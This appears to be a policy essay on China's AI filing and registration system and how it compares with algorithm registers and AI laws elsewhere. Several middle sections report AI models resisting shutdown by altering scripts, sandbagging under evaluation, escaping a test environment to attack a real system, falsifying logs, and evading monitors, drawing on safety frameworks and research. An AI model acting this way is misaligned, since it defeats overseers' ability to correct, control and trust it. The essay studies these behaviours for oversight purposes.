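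Similar priorities appear in national law. Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. In a Party newspaper essay, translated by Cowhig (2026) as *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, law professor Zou Xuegeng wrote that Article 20 treats AI neither as a danger to contain nor as exempt from regulation. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that the amendment put no new binding duties on AI developers.

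On balance, industrial policy better explains why the scheme is limited than why it exists. The state wants companies to release products quickly and wants to protect their trade secrets, so it has reason to limit what it asks. Protecting trade secrets is also why the CAC publishes so little of each filing. Officials do get a useful overview of the industry from the lists.

### Keeping AI under human control

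The main evidence for this motive is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a set of nonbinding guidelines that the standards committee TC260 has issued every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. It lists AI risks and proposes ways to reduce them.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) listed poor explainability among the risks inherent in the technology, and described AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control as an extreme possibility. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares Version 1.0 to a declaration and Version 2.0 (2025) to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for emergencies, and recommended that people keep the final decision at critical stages.

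TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes events as well as possibilities. It reports that some models, when told to stop, have altered or disabled the script that would shut them down. Others have recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. It also mentions a model that broke out of a test environment and attacked a real system to improve its score. This matches an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One of the framework's five principles now concerns preventing loss of control, and it ends with the demand that AI always remain under human control.

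The framework calls for explainable AI because the reasoning of deep-learning systems is opaque, which may make it hard to predict or attribute their outputs, correct faults quickly and trace who is responsible. The Party had a similar complaint about Toutiao, where an algorithm had made a decision and officials could find nobody to hold responsible for it. The framework criticises closed models, whose makers keep the weights to themselves, because outsiders can hardly audit their safety mechanisms. It also warns that users of open models can remove the safeguards.

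In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay under the name Qing Yuan. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. A shorter version published on the journal's website eleven days later kept the warning.

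The essay's proposed remedies matter more for a legibility norm than its warning does. It calls for monitoring, early warning, emergency response and AI that stays under human control, but not for AI whose reasoning people can understand. Zhong Yan's July commentary on the Hugging Face incident, published on the same website, comes a little closer by calling for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and a mechanism for tracing their behaviour afterwards. However, tracing an agent's actions would not necessarily show officials why it took them.

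This concern may have only limited influence on policy. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That judgement predates the incidents of 2026. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but that the government had not made up its mind about it. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, describes similarly mixed signals that September. Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI must remain under human control, and the same month his foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow frontier development as "fearmongering".

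So far, the filing system barely reflects this concern. The 2025 standard mostly tests content, and the published lists of filing documents include nothing on whether a model resists shutdown or behaves differently under evaluation. This could change fairly soon. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 drafted a plan for turning the first framework into technical standards within four months. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told the state television programme *News 1+1* that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators can measure companies against it.

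The fear of losing control of AI is hard to separate neatly from the Party's interest in controlling information. Sheehan and Singer describe it as a fear that AI will escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A Chinese official may sincerely worry about a model that ignores its operators and also see a chatbot that departs from the Party's line as a small example of the same problem. Foreign governments could share the first worry while rejecting the second.

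### Who can use the information?

People who see the filing system as an instrument of political control can point to its origins and to the secrecy of most of what companies submit. Others stress that the same rules give Chinese citizens rights against powerful companies, a few of which users elsewhere would envy. Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more to a person depends on whether their complaint is against a company or an official.

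Users have gained some real power over companies. They can turn off a recommendation feed without anyone's permission, ask for an explanation, or complain to the platform, and during the 2026 campaign the CAC opened a special channel for complaints about AI. But the strongest remedies depend on officials deciding to act. Strikes by delivery workers had been increasing before the *Renwu* article appeared, and police often detained their leaders. A prominent labour organiser was arrested early in 2021, a few months before the government ordered the platforms to treat riders better. The state relieves a grievance while preventing the people who hold it from organising, a combination Sheehan calls part of its playbook.

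Individual users still struggle to learn why an algorithm treated them as it did. In *Reining in AI Power*, an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Cao (2026) concedes that users may have no idea and that regulators find it hard to trace an algorithm's logic. Cao wants clearer explanations for more consequential decisions, such as those in lending, hiring and healthcare, but would not require companies to disclose their source code.

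Courts offer another route, with a similar difficulty. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the provider of a software-based generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The provider's security self-assessment could be very useful evidence of what it knew, but the injured user does not have access to the copy held by the regulator.

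The algorithm rules give users almost no protection against the state. If a topic disappears from Weibo's hot search because an official phoned the company, the user's rights to notice and explanation apply to Weibo, which has every reason not to mention the call. Chinese law allows citizens to sue government agencies over particular decisions, but a user would first have to find out that a decision had been made. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to state bodies, but lets them handle people's data without notice if giving notice would obstruct official duties. Sheehan compares China's registry with New York City's directory, which covers algorithms that public agencies use so that residents can watch their government, whereas China's covers algorithms that private companies use.

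The rules also make users more visible to the state. The deep synthesis provisions require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone or identity card number, before letting them publish. Providers must also review users' inputs and the system's outputs, by software or by hand. A generative AI provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must keep a record and report the activity to the authorities. The recommendation rules require platforms to keep logs and to help officials with data during inspections.

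If a chatbot declines to say whether a rumour about a failing bank is true, the person who asked may never learn whether it did so because of its training, a blocked keyword or an instruction from the regulator. But an official who wanted to know who had asked about the bank could use the company's logs to trace an account to a phone number and a name.

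## Does filing let the regulator understand the systems?

The CAC learns from the filings that a system exists, who runs it and how the company describes it. For public chatbots, officials also learn how the model answers their questions. There is no good evidence that they can tell why a model gives a particular answer. Nobody, in China or elsewhere, can explain the internal workings of a large language model well enough to predict its behaviour in general. The Chinese system reaches the third of the five levels of legibility for public generative AI and the second for most other algorithms.

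| Level | Algorithm filing | Large-model filing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence and operator | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Documents | Yes, but the company writes them | Yes, in more detail, but the company writes them |
| 3. Tested behaviour | No comparable test | Yes, before launch |
| 4. Reasons for a decision | Only for a simple algorithm that the company describes fully | No evidence |
| 5. Internal mechanism | Only for a simple algorithm that the company describes fully | No |

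These are the most that officials could learn. What they learn in practice depends on whether they can judge the material they receive.

### Can officials check what companies tell them?

The best-known evidence about the CAC's expertise suggests that it is limited. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors and simple language to communicate with the agency's officials. But this was one meeting, held in 2022 or earlier, and engineers often talk to their own executives in much the same way.

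Pi and colleagues give officials more credit, because they think the separate self-assessment templates for each category of algorithm show a sophisticated grasp of how the technologies differ. A ranking algorithm, for example, poses different risks from a chatbot. But checking the answers takes more expertise than writing the questions, and Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

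The CAC may be getting some of the expertise it lacks from outside organisations, which lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 were running its tests. These organisations have people who know how to test a model, but relying on them means that officials depend on the testers as well as on the company.

The volume of work is another constraint. One lawyer described a backlog of filings in 2024. Bit Wise points out that the CAC had a similar problem with its security assessments for companies that send data abroad, which it relaxed in spring 2024 partly because it could not keep up with the applications. In August 2024 the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and reduce companies' costs. By 2026 the CAC was adding about 50 generative AI services to its list each month, or more than two every working day.

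Faster processing might mean that officials have become better at testing, that companies arrive better prepared because they have the 2025 standard, or that the checks have become shallower. Outsiders cannot tell which. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily observe how regulators verify technical submissions, what procedures they follow or whether they have enough capacity. For the same reason, sceptics cannot show that the CAC approves filings without scrutinising them.

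### Obedience without understanding

A regulator can get the behavior it wants from a chatbot without knowing how the chatbot works. Suppose officials ask a chatbot about a hundred troubled banks, object to twenty of its answers and withhold the filing number. The company could retrain the model, remove certain news stories from its training data or add "bank run" to its list of blocked words. Any of these changes might produce the same score when the officials repeat the test, so they would learn almost nothing from it about why the chatbot answers as it does.

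The repairs would differ in their effects on questions that were not in the test. Blocking a word does not affect questions that avoid it, while retraining can change answers on unrelated subjects. An official who knew how the repair worked could anticipate these differences, but one who knows only the test score has to keep testing.

Chinese companies use filters that sit outside the model. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 potentially sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They asked each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated each of the 240 queries five times. They counted only blocking by separate software, not refusals written by the model.

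Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once. Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot, blocked 117, DeepSeek 88, Alibaba's Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. Some filters stopped a question before the model responded, and others removed an answer the model had begun to write. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model wrote a short factual answer naming Xi Jinping, and a filter replaced it with a content warning.

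An official with a test account would see the warning and might reasonably count it as a safe response. But the underlying model would still answer, which the official could discover only by looking beyond what the chatbot displayed. The filters on answers were also much less consistent than those on questions, so a chatbot could pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

All five companies operated under the same regulations, yet their filters blocked very different numbers of queries. Doubao's low figure doesn't prove that it is more open, because its developers may have trained the model itself to avoid sensitive subjects. The regulator evidently accepts different technical designs as long as the result is satisfactory.

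In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones, using 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

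| Model | Origin | Refusals to questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five Llama and GPT models | United States | 0 to 2.8% |

The Chinese models generally gave shorter answers too, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models in that part of the study.

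Pan and Xu then looked for explanations other than regulation. If the Chinese-language training data were responsible, refusals should largely disappear when the questions are in English. Refusals did fall in English, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were just worse, they should also do badly on harmless questions, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics.

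The timing of the models' release also suggests that regulation contributes to refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least often among the Chinese models, was the only one of the four released before the generative AI measures took effect in August 2023. But this is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish causation.

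Pan and Xu quote more direct evidence that regulation changes companies' behavior, from the CAC's account of its 2025 campaign against AI abuses. The agency says that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that companies including the security firm 360 improved their software's ability to block politically sensitive and pornographic material. This account and the study's comparisons make it likely that regulation causes a good part of the difference. The filing procedure's contribution is harder to estimate because companies also face penalties, campaigns and older censorship laws.

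Some political influence reaches models outside the filing process, through state media in their training data. A study of Chinese state media in training data, published in *Nature* and described by Fortune (2026), found that several Claude and GPT models, made by the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent. No Chinese official had to approve those models for the phrases to get in. A Chinese model's political answer could likewise come from what the state publishes, from what the developer did to pass the test, or from both.

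### From behaviour to reasons

Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, and the model refused. They could only guess why, and suggested it might be reacting to nearby rock inscriptions that praise Mao Zedong. An official with a test account would also have to guess why the model refused.

False answers raise the same problem. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Its developer might have trained it to avoid discussing him, or the model might have had little information about him and generated a false biography. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, and a regulator concerned about accuracy would want a different fix for each.

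Officials could investigate further by changing one detail at a time, such as asking about other parts of the Great Wall or other places with Maoist inscriptions. Behavioural tests like these can support or weaken a suspected reason for a refusal. But somebody must first think of the reason, and doing this much work for each refusal is impractical across more than a thousand services.

Reading the model's chain of thought is quicker, and officials with a test account can do this if the product displays it. The published lists of filing documents don't mention the chain of thought. Officials also couldn't fully rely on it, because a model may leave out things that affect its answer.

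Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Many of the techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, and their limits are poorly understood.

On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make this kind of oversight possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

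The Chinese news site ifeng summarised the measurements in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned 'mental arithmetic' and can evade monitoring?"). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing out any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could reach a fairly complicated decision and leave no trace of it in the text.

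Recent models were also better at leaving specified material out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching, which would be a problem for any law requiring companies to let officials read that reasoning.

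Inspections have a related weakness. If a chatbot recognised the CAC's test accounts, officials might learn only how it behaves when inspected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of episodes whether it was being evaluated. The models ifeng names are American, so they are indirect evidence about Chinese chatbots.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Overseers therefore have partial access to the fourth level of legibility, and they may be losing it for the most capable models.

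Interpretability research could let an overseer check a model's reasons without trusting what the model writes. Sheehan and Du wondered in 2022 when, if ever, the field would become useful to regulators. Researchers have since learned to find parts of a network that represent particular concepts and to trace some of its computations, but they cannot yet explain most of what a leading model does.

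Chinese laboratories are working on the problem too. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) lists a March 2026 paper from Shanghai AI Lab on the internal origins of "moral indifference" in language models. The CAC could begin such research on models with published weights without asking the company for anything. But it lacks a reliable method, and new filing powers would not provide one.

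### What can a filing reveal about an agent?

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. However, companies submit filings for services, and most of the required tests cover single answers rather than sequences of steps.

Suppose a user tells an agent to keep her savings safe, and the agent comes across a rumour that her bank is failing. It might ask her what to do, or it might move the money and send a warning to her contacts. The agent forms its plan only after it receives the task, and may revise the plan after every step. An official who had read the filing would know who runs the agent and perhaps that it can make payments. To learn the plan, somebody would have to watch the agent at work or reconstruct its actions afterwards.

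*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts in companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups. It divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after an incident. China's filing system is mainly an audit before deployment, but the agent in this example would cause trouble during operation.

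Chinese authorities have begun to address agents separately. In spring 2026 the standards committee TC260 published a 90-page report on agent safety. According to Concordia AI, it identifies 11 threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report concentrates on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also suggests limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. These are proposals, as are the passages on agents in the Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which China Daily covers in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

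Ann Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that a national standard from June 2026 gives agents digital identities. If an identity accompanies each action, an investigator could work out which agent made a money transfer and whom to ask about it. This extends the first level of legibility from services to agents.

Courts may encourage companies to keep better records. Yablonskaya notes that, under the official commentary on the Supreme People's Court's opinion, developers and providers bear a greater duty of care relative to users as AI becomes more autonomous. A provider that expects to defend an agent's decision in court has good reason to keep evidence of how the agent reached it.

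Requirements for human intervention have proved harder to impose. A draft regulation on AI companions, published in December 2025, required providers to have a person take over a conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was considering suicide. The final version, which took effect in July 2026, instead requires "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI interprets this and similar changes as removing duties that companies would have struggled to carry out at scale. A rule requiring a person to approve every important action by an agent would face the same difficulty, probably on a larger scale.

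Logs are easier to require, and the 2022 provisions already oblige recommendation platforms to keep them. But a log of an agent's actions would show that it moved the money at 10.14, but not why. The agent might also tamper with the log. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten leading models in dilemmas where they could complete the task only by acting maliciously. Eight misbehaved in more than 65 per cent of cases. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid their errors.

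These scenarios were deliberately difficult, but ifeng mentions that OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their own activity. In those cases, the agents' written reasoning still showed what they were doing. A useful logging rule would therefore have to prevent agents from altering their logs, and would preferably preserve their written reasoning too.

AISI's results also suggest that records of actions are not enough. In a simulation, its researchers asked models to leave a restricted environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected version, 45 per cent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The developer's safeguards were off, and the 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of episodes in which the model declined to try. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts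 that required the most complicated actions.

Monitoring written reasoning has the opposite weakness. Brodsky (2026) explains in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that it can fail when that reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

Automated diagnosis might let a regulator review far more agents than its staff could by hand. Shanghai AI Lab has released AgentDoG, a monitoring system that flags an agent's unsafe behaviour and tries to explain where the risk came from and how the agent failed. Its developers published a test set of 500 human-verified agent interactions involving about 1,575 tools. AgentDoG's explanations would still be one AI system's interpretation of another, and officials would need an independent way to check them.

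### The case for an incomplete register

Sheehan and Du knew most of the 2022 system's weaknesses and still thought it worth building. In their view, officials previously "didn't know what they didn't know". With even a skeletal record of the country's influential algorithms, officials can see what information they lack and have a basis for demanding more.

Pi and colleagues make a similar argument about the register as a whole. Individual entries may be vague, but together they show how quickly generative AI is growing, which firms dominate it and where they are located. The files can also be useful in an emergency. Because local offices record which model each registered app calls, officials who discovered a dangerous fault in one model could quickly identify many of the products that depend on it, even if they didn't understand the fault.

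The register also gives officials a named person at each company. This partly solves the problem Toutiao created when it replaced editors with an algorithm, because officials again have someone to summon. They can hold that person responsible for the system even if he or she cannot explain it.

The strongest argument for the register is that officials can keep extending it. Pi and colleagues use Sheehan's term "regulatory scaffolding" for a structure that lets a regulator add requirements one at a time while its staff gain experience. The CAC extended the filing duty from recommendation algorithms to chatbots. In 2025 it added rules on labelling AI-generated content to the existing procedure, and the draft rules on AI companions again included registration. Pi and colleagues also discuss proposals to link registers to incident reports so that regulators can trace a harm to a particular system.

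This shows that filing is useful, and it resolves most of the practical doubt about political content. A government that wants chatbots to avoid certain subjects needs to detect and punish disobedience, and the CAC can do both. Filing helps much less when a government worries that a model might behave well for inspectors and differently elsewhere, because the tests cannot reveal a difference that appears only outside testing.

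Sheehan and Du compare the register with China's early attempts to control the internet, which many observers called clumsy and futile until officials had learned enough to tighten them. The comparison is limited because censors could always read social media posts, and mainly needed more staff, better software and more power over the platforms. Similar resources would help the CAC run better tests and demand fuller documents, but would not make a neural network readable. For now, the most useful addition would probably be a duty to preserve agents' written reasoning, while it is still informative, together with protected logs of their actions.

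## Do other governments want comprehensible AI for the same reasons?

Other governments also want a record of the AI systems in use, but mostly for different reasons from China's. China requires companies to report their systems to officials, while Britain requires its own departments to tell the public about theirs. The European Union does some of each. In the United States, California requires the developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Nearly all of these rules require a description of a system rather than an understanding of how it works inside.

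| Scheme | Who discloses | To whom | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filings | Companies with services open to the public | The regulator, with a summary for the public | No lawful launch; takedowns and fines |
| Britain's recording standard | Central government bodies | The public | No penalty, but a condition of digital spending |
| Dutch and Canadian registers | Public bodies | The public and other departments | No set penalty |
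| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Regulators, business customers and the public | Fines |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Regulators, auditors, approved researchers and the public | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California's frontier law | Developers of the most powerful models | The public and a state agency | Up to $1 million per violation |

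### Britain's register of the state's own tools

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template on which British public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The government launched it as a voluntary scheme in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central government in February 2024. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a department must publish a record if a tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it deals with the public directly. A program that turns handwriting into text needs no record when archivists use it on old documents, but needs one when it reads application forms, because it might misread some people's writing and harm their applications.

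The first tier of each record is a short description with a contact address. The second covers the tool's architecture, data and performance, the process it replaced, the alternatives the department considered, how staff review its output and how a person can appeal. The government originally meant to release the second tier only on request, but now publishes both. A British reader can therefore learn much more about a benefits algorithm than a Chinese reader can about Weibo's hot search. However, the department writes the record, one of its senior officials answers for its accuracy, and nobody outside the department checks it.

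Pi and colleagues found that departments had published fewer than ten records in 2022 and about eighty by 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the total at 125 in spring 2026. It adds that the government kept a promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March 2025. Since departments identify the tools themselves, this is better evidence of their diligence with known tools than of how many tools exist.

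A department that ignores the standard breaks no law. A House of Lords committee argued in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries. PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reports that the government's guidance on digital spending now requires departments to comply with the standard. This is a partial substitute for those measures, because it gives the officials who approve spending a reason to ask whether a record exists, though probably not whether it is accurate.

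The British motive is largely fear of how the state itself might use algorithms. *Designing transparency for government AI* cites the algorithm that estimated exam grades in 2020, which favoured private-school pupils, and Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent welfare recipients false debts. It argues that secrecy made such failures worse, because outsiders could have spotted some of the problems before the tools were used. The official guidance also mentions public trust, shared learning between departments and clearer expectations for suppliers.

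### A police tool and its missing assessments

In 2022 Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, two English forces, published a record for a tool they were still building, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool (DARAT). After each reported incident, the tool would predict whether further abuse was likely within a year and how serious it would be. Officers were relying on a 27-item questionnaire, which graded only 46.83 per cent of cases correctly when the forces tested it against their new definitions of risk. An early version of DARAT did about 20 percentage points better and was nearly three times as sensitive to cases that ended in serious harm.

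The record is unusually frank. It describes the police data behind the model, including reports of missing persons, and lists 46 risks, such as bias, deliberate manipulation and officers following the model when they should use their own judgement. The forces also wrote that an officer would probably need stronger evidence to lower the tool's grade than to raise it, and that they had not yet designed a way to appeal.

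They promised two further documents, an algorithmic impact assessment and an equality impact assessment, after finishing the design and before putting the tool into use. Pi and colleagues found that neither had appeared by 2025, and learned from a separate report by Amnesty International UK that the project was on hold. In May 2026 the record still described DARAT as in development, with "N/A" in the fields for the assessment's description and date.

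The forces may not have broken their promise, since it depended on a launch that apparently never happened. They also had no duty to publish the record, because the mandatory policy covers only central government tools that have reached at least a pilot. But they did not keep the record up to date. A victim of abuse who looked up the tool in 2025 would have concluded that the police were still developing it, and no official outside the forces was responsible for correcting the page.

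A deadline might have helped, but China gives companies ten working days to report a change, and its public list of large models rarely records one.

### The Dutch and Canadian registers

The Netherlands has many more entries than Britain, partly because its register includes local government. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations. The number of descriptions had grown by about 40 per cent in eleven months. Amsterdam had published 69, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, while Maastricht had joined the register but published none. Asten, a small southern municipality, had 13 entries, while Breda, a city with about ten times as many inhabitants, had two. Asten seems unlikely to use more algorithms than Breda, so its staff have probably been more conscientious about reporting them or count them differently.

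Because of gaps like these, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wants the government to make registration mandatory for public bodies (*Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*, "Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve", 2025). The justice and asylum ministers already treat registration as a duty. They told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that their organisations had identified 32 algorithms and AI systems they were obliged to publish, and planned to do so by the end of 2025.

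Canada published its first federal register of AI systems on 28 November 2025, listing more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. The minister responsible spoke of public trust, but Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) gives at least as much space to management. The register should help departments plan, find efficiencies and avoid duplicating work, so it makes the government more legible to itself as well as to citizens. This is closer to Scott's original meaning than most talk of open government, because a central ministry faces the same difficulty with dozens of departments as a distant capital did with its villages.

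*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register. Government employees are the users of 86 per cent of the systems, many of which search documents, summarise them or draft text. About a fifth of the systems use personal information, and nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. The border agency's SSAName3, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system.

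Das and colleagues focused mainly on what departments leave out. The entries describe what a tool can do and how much time it should save, but they rarely explain how staff learn to use it, how often it makes mistakes or when an official should overrule it. One entry describes a system that verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers, and covers the difficult cases with the phrase "when certain criteria are met". Officials have to use judgement in those cases, and the register doesn't show the public how they do it.

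The study examined a first draft, but Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, notes that the government released the data set as a starting point for public consultation and that the final version may differ in form and content. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026) promises a second version by the end of 2026. The planned contents include how each model was trained and what the department does about quality, bias and privacy. This information would answer some of the criticism, but the plan does not mention the discretion of the officials who use the tools.

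### Is it transparency theatre?

Critics call registers that look open but explain little "transparency theater". As Pi and colleagues summarise the argument, an entry is often too general for anyone to understand a decision, let alone challenge it, and its existence may reassure people who have good reason to worry. Das and colleagues similarly see a risk that Canada's register becomes a "performative compliance exercise". A traveller can learn from the register that SSAName3 exists and how many data banks it uses, but not whether it flagged her or what she could do about it.

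Pi and colleagues do not try to settle whether registers deliver transparency, but they point out that China's entries, though vague, give an overview when read together. This applies to Britain's departments too. The paper adds that preparing a record affects the people who prepare it. The DARAT team, for example, had to respond to a question about appeals and admit that it had no answer yet.

The police case supports both sides. The record misled readers about the state of the project, as the critics would expect. But outsiders could notice the missing assessments only because the forces had published a form with an empty space for them, and Amnesty used the register's data in its investigation of police algorithms. The charge of theatre is therefore fair where a government treats the number of entries as proof of accountability, and from the point of view of most people an algorithm affects.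 It is too strong for registers in general, since journalists and campaigners have used them.

The usefulness of Britain's register depends on outsiders, who do the checking that the CAC does for itself in China. They can do this only because they are free to publish what they find, so the same register would be much less useful in a country that jailed its critics.

### The European Union asks companies to answer to several audiences

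The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing as high-risk. Providers of these systems must write detailed technical documentation for regulators, build in automatic logging and register the systems in an EU database, most of which will be public. They must also design the systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. A person harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

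These provisions come closer than anything else in this comparison to a general demand for comprehensible AI. They are also late. Companies expected most of the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

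| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the act's remaining rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. China already has a standard with numerical pass marks for chatbots. It finished its standard sooner partly because counting unacceptable answers is easier than specifying what makes a hiring system fair or its output interpretable.

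The amendment also reduced some of the paperwork. A provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it is in a high-risk area. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the provider must still document its reasoning and register the system, but with less information than before. The public will at least be able to see which companies have exempted themselves.

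General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have separate rules that the delay did not affect. Their developers must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, inform the companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission may evaluate a model itself and demand access to it, including its source code. On paper, these powers go further than China's filings, in which companies do not appear to hand over code. But the CAC questions every public chatbot before launch, while the Commission may use its powers when it sees a reason to.

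Sheehan and Du thought in 2022 that the closest parallel to China's algorithm registry was another European law, the Digital Services Act. The Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. These services must tell users the main factors behind their recommendations and offer a feed that does not depend on profiling. They must also undergo an independent audit every year and publish the report. Regulators can require them to explain the design and logic of their algorithms, and approved researchers can apply for internal data.

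The Commission has enforced some of this. In December 2025 it fined the social media company X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

The EU's motives partly resemble China's. EU officials, like Chinese ones, worry about what recommendation systems do to public debate, and the European act requires large platforms to assess their effects on elections and civic discourse. American officials have accused the EU of censorship over the act. But it gives information to auditors, researchers and users as well as to officials, and platforms can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. It also has no equivalent of the Chinese duty to promote "mainstream value orientations". A researcher could use data obtained under the act to show that a platform favoured the government's side, an opportunity that China's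 filing system gives nobody outside the state.

### The United States splits the task

American federal agencies have published inventories of their AI uses since the first Trump administration ordered them to in 2020. The inventories resemble the British and Canadian registers, and the 2024 edition listed more than 1,700 uses. Guidance from the White House budget office in April 2025 kept the requirement and added a rule that Britain lacks. Agencies must test any "high-impact" AI use, such as one that affects someone's access to a government benefit, and assess its effects. If an agency doesn't do this, it must stop the use unless a senior official in the agency grants a waiver.

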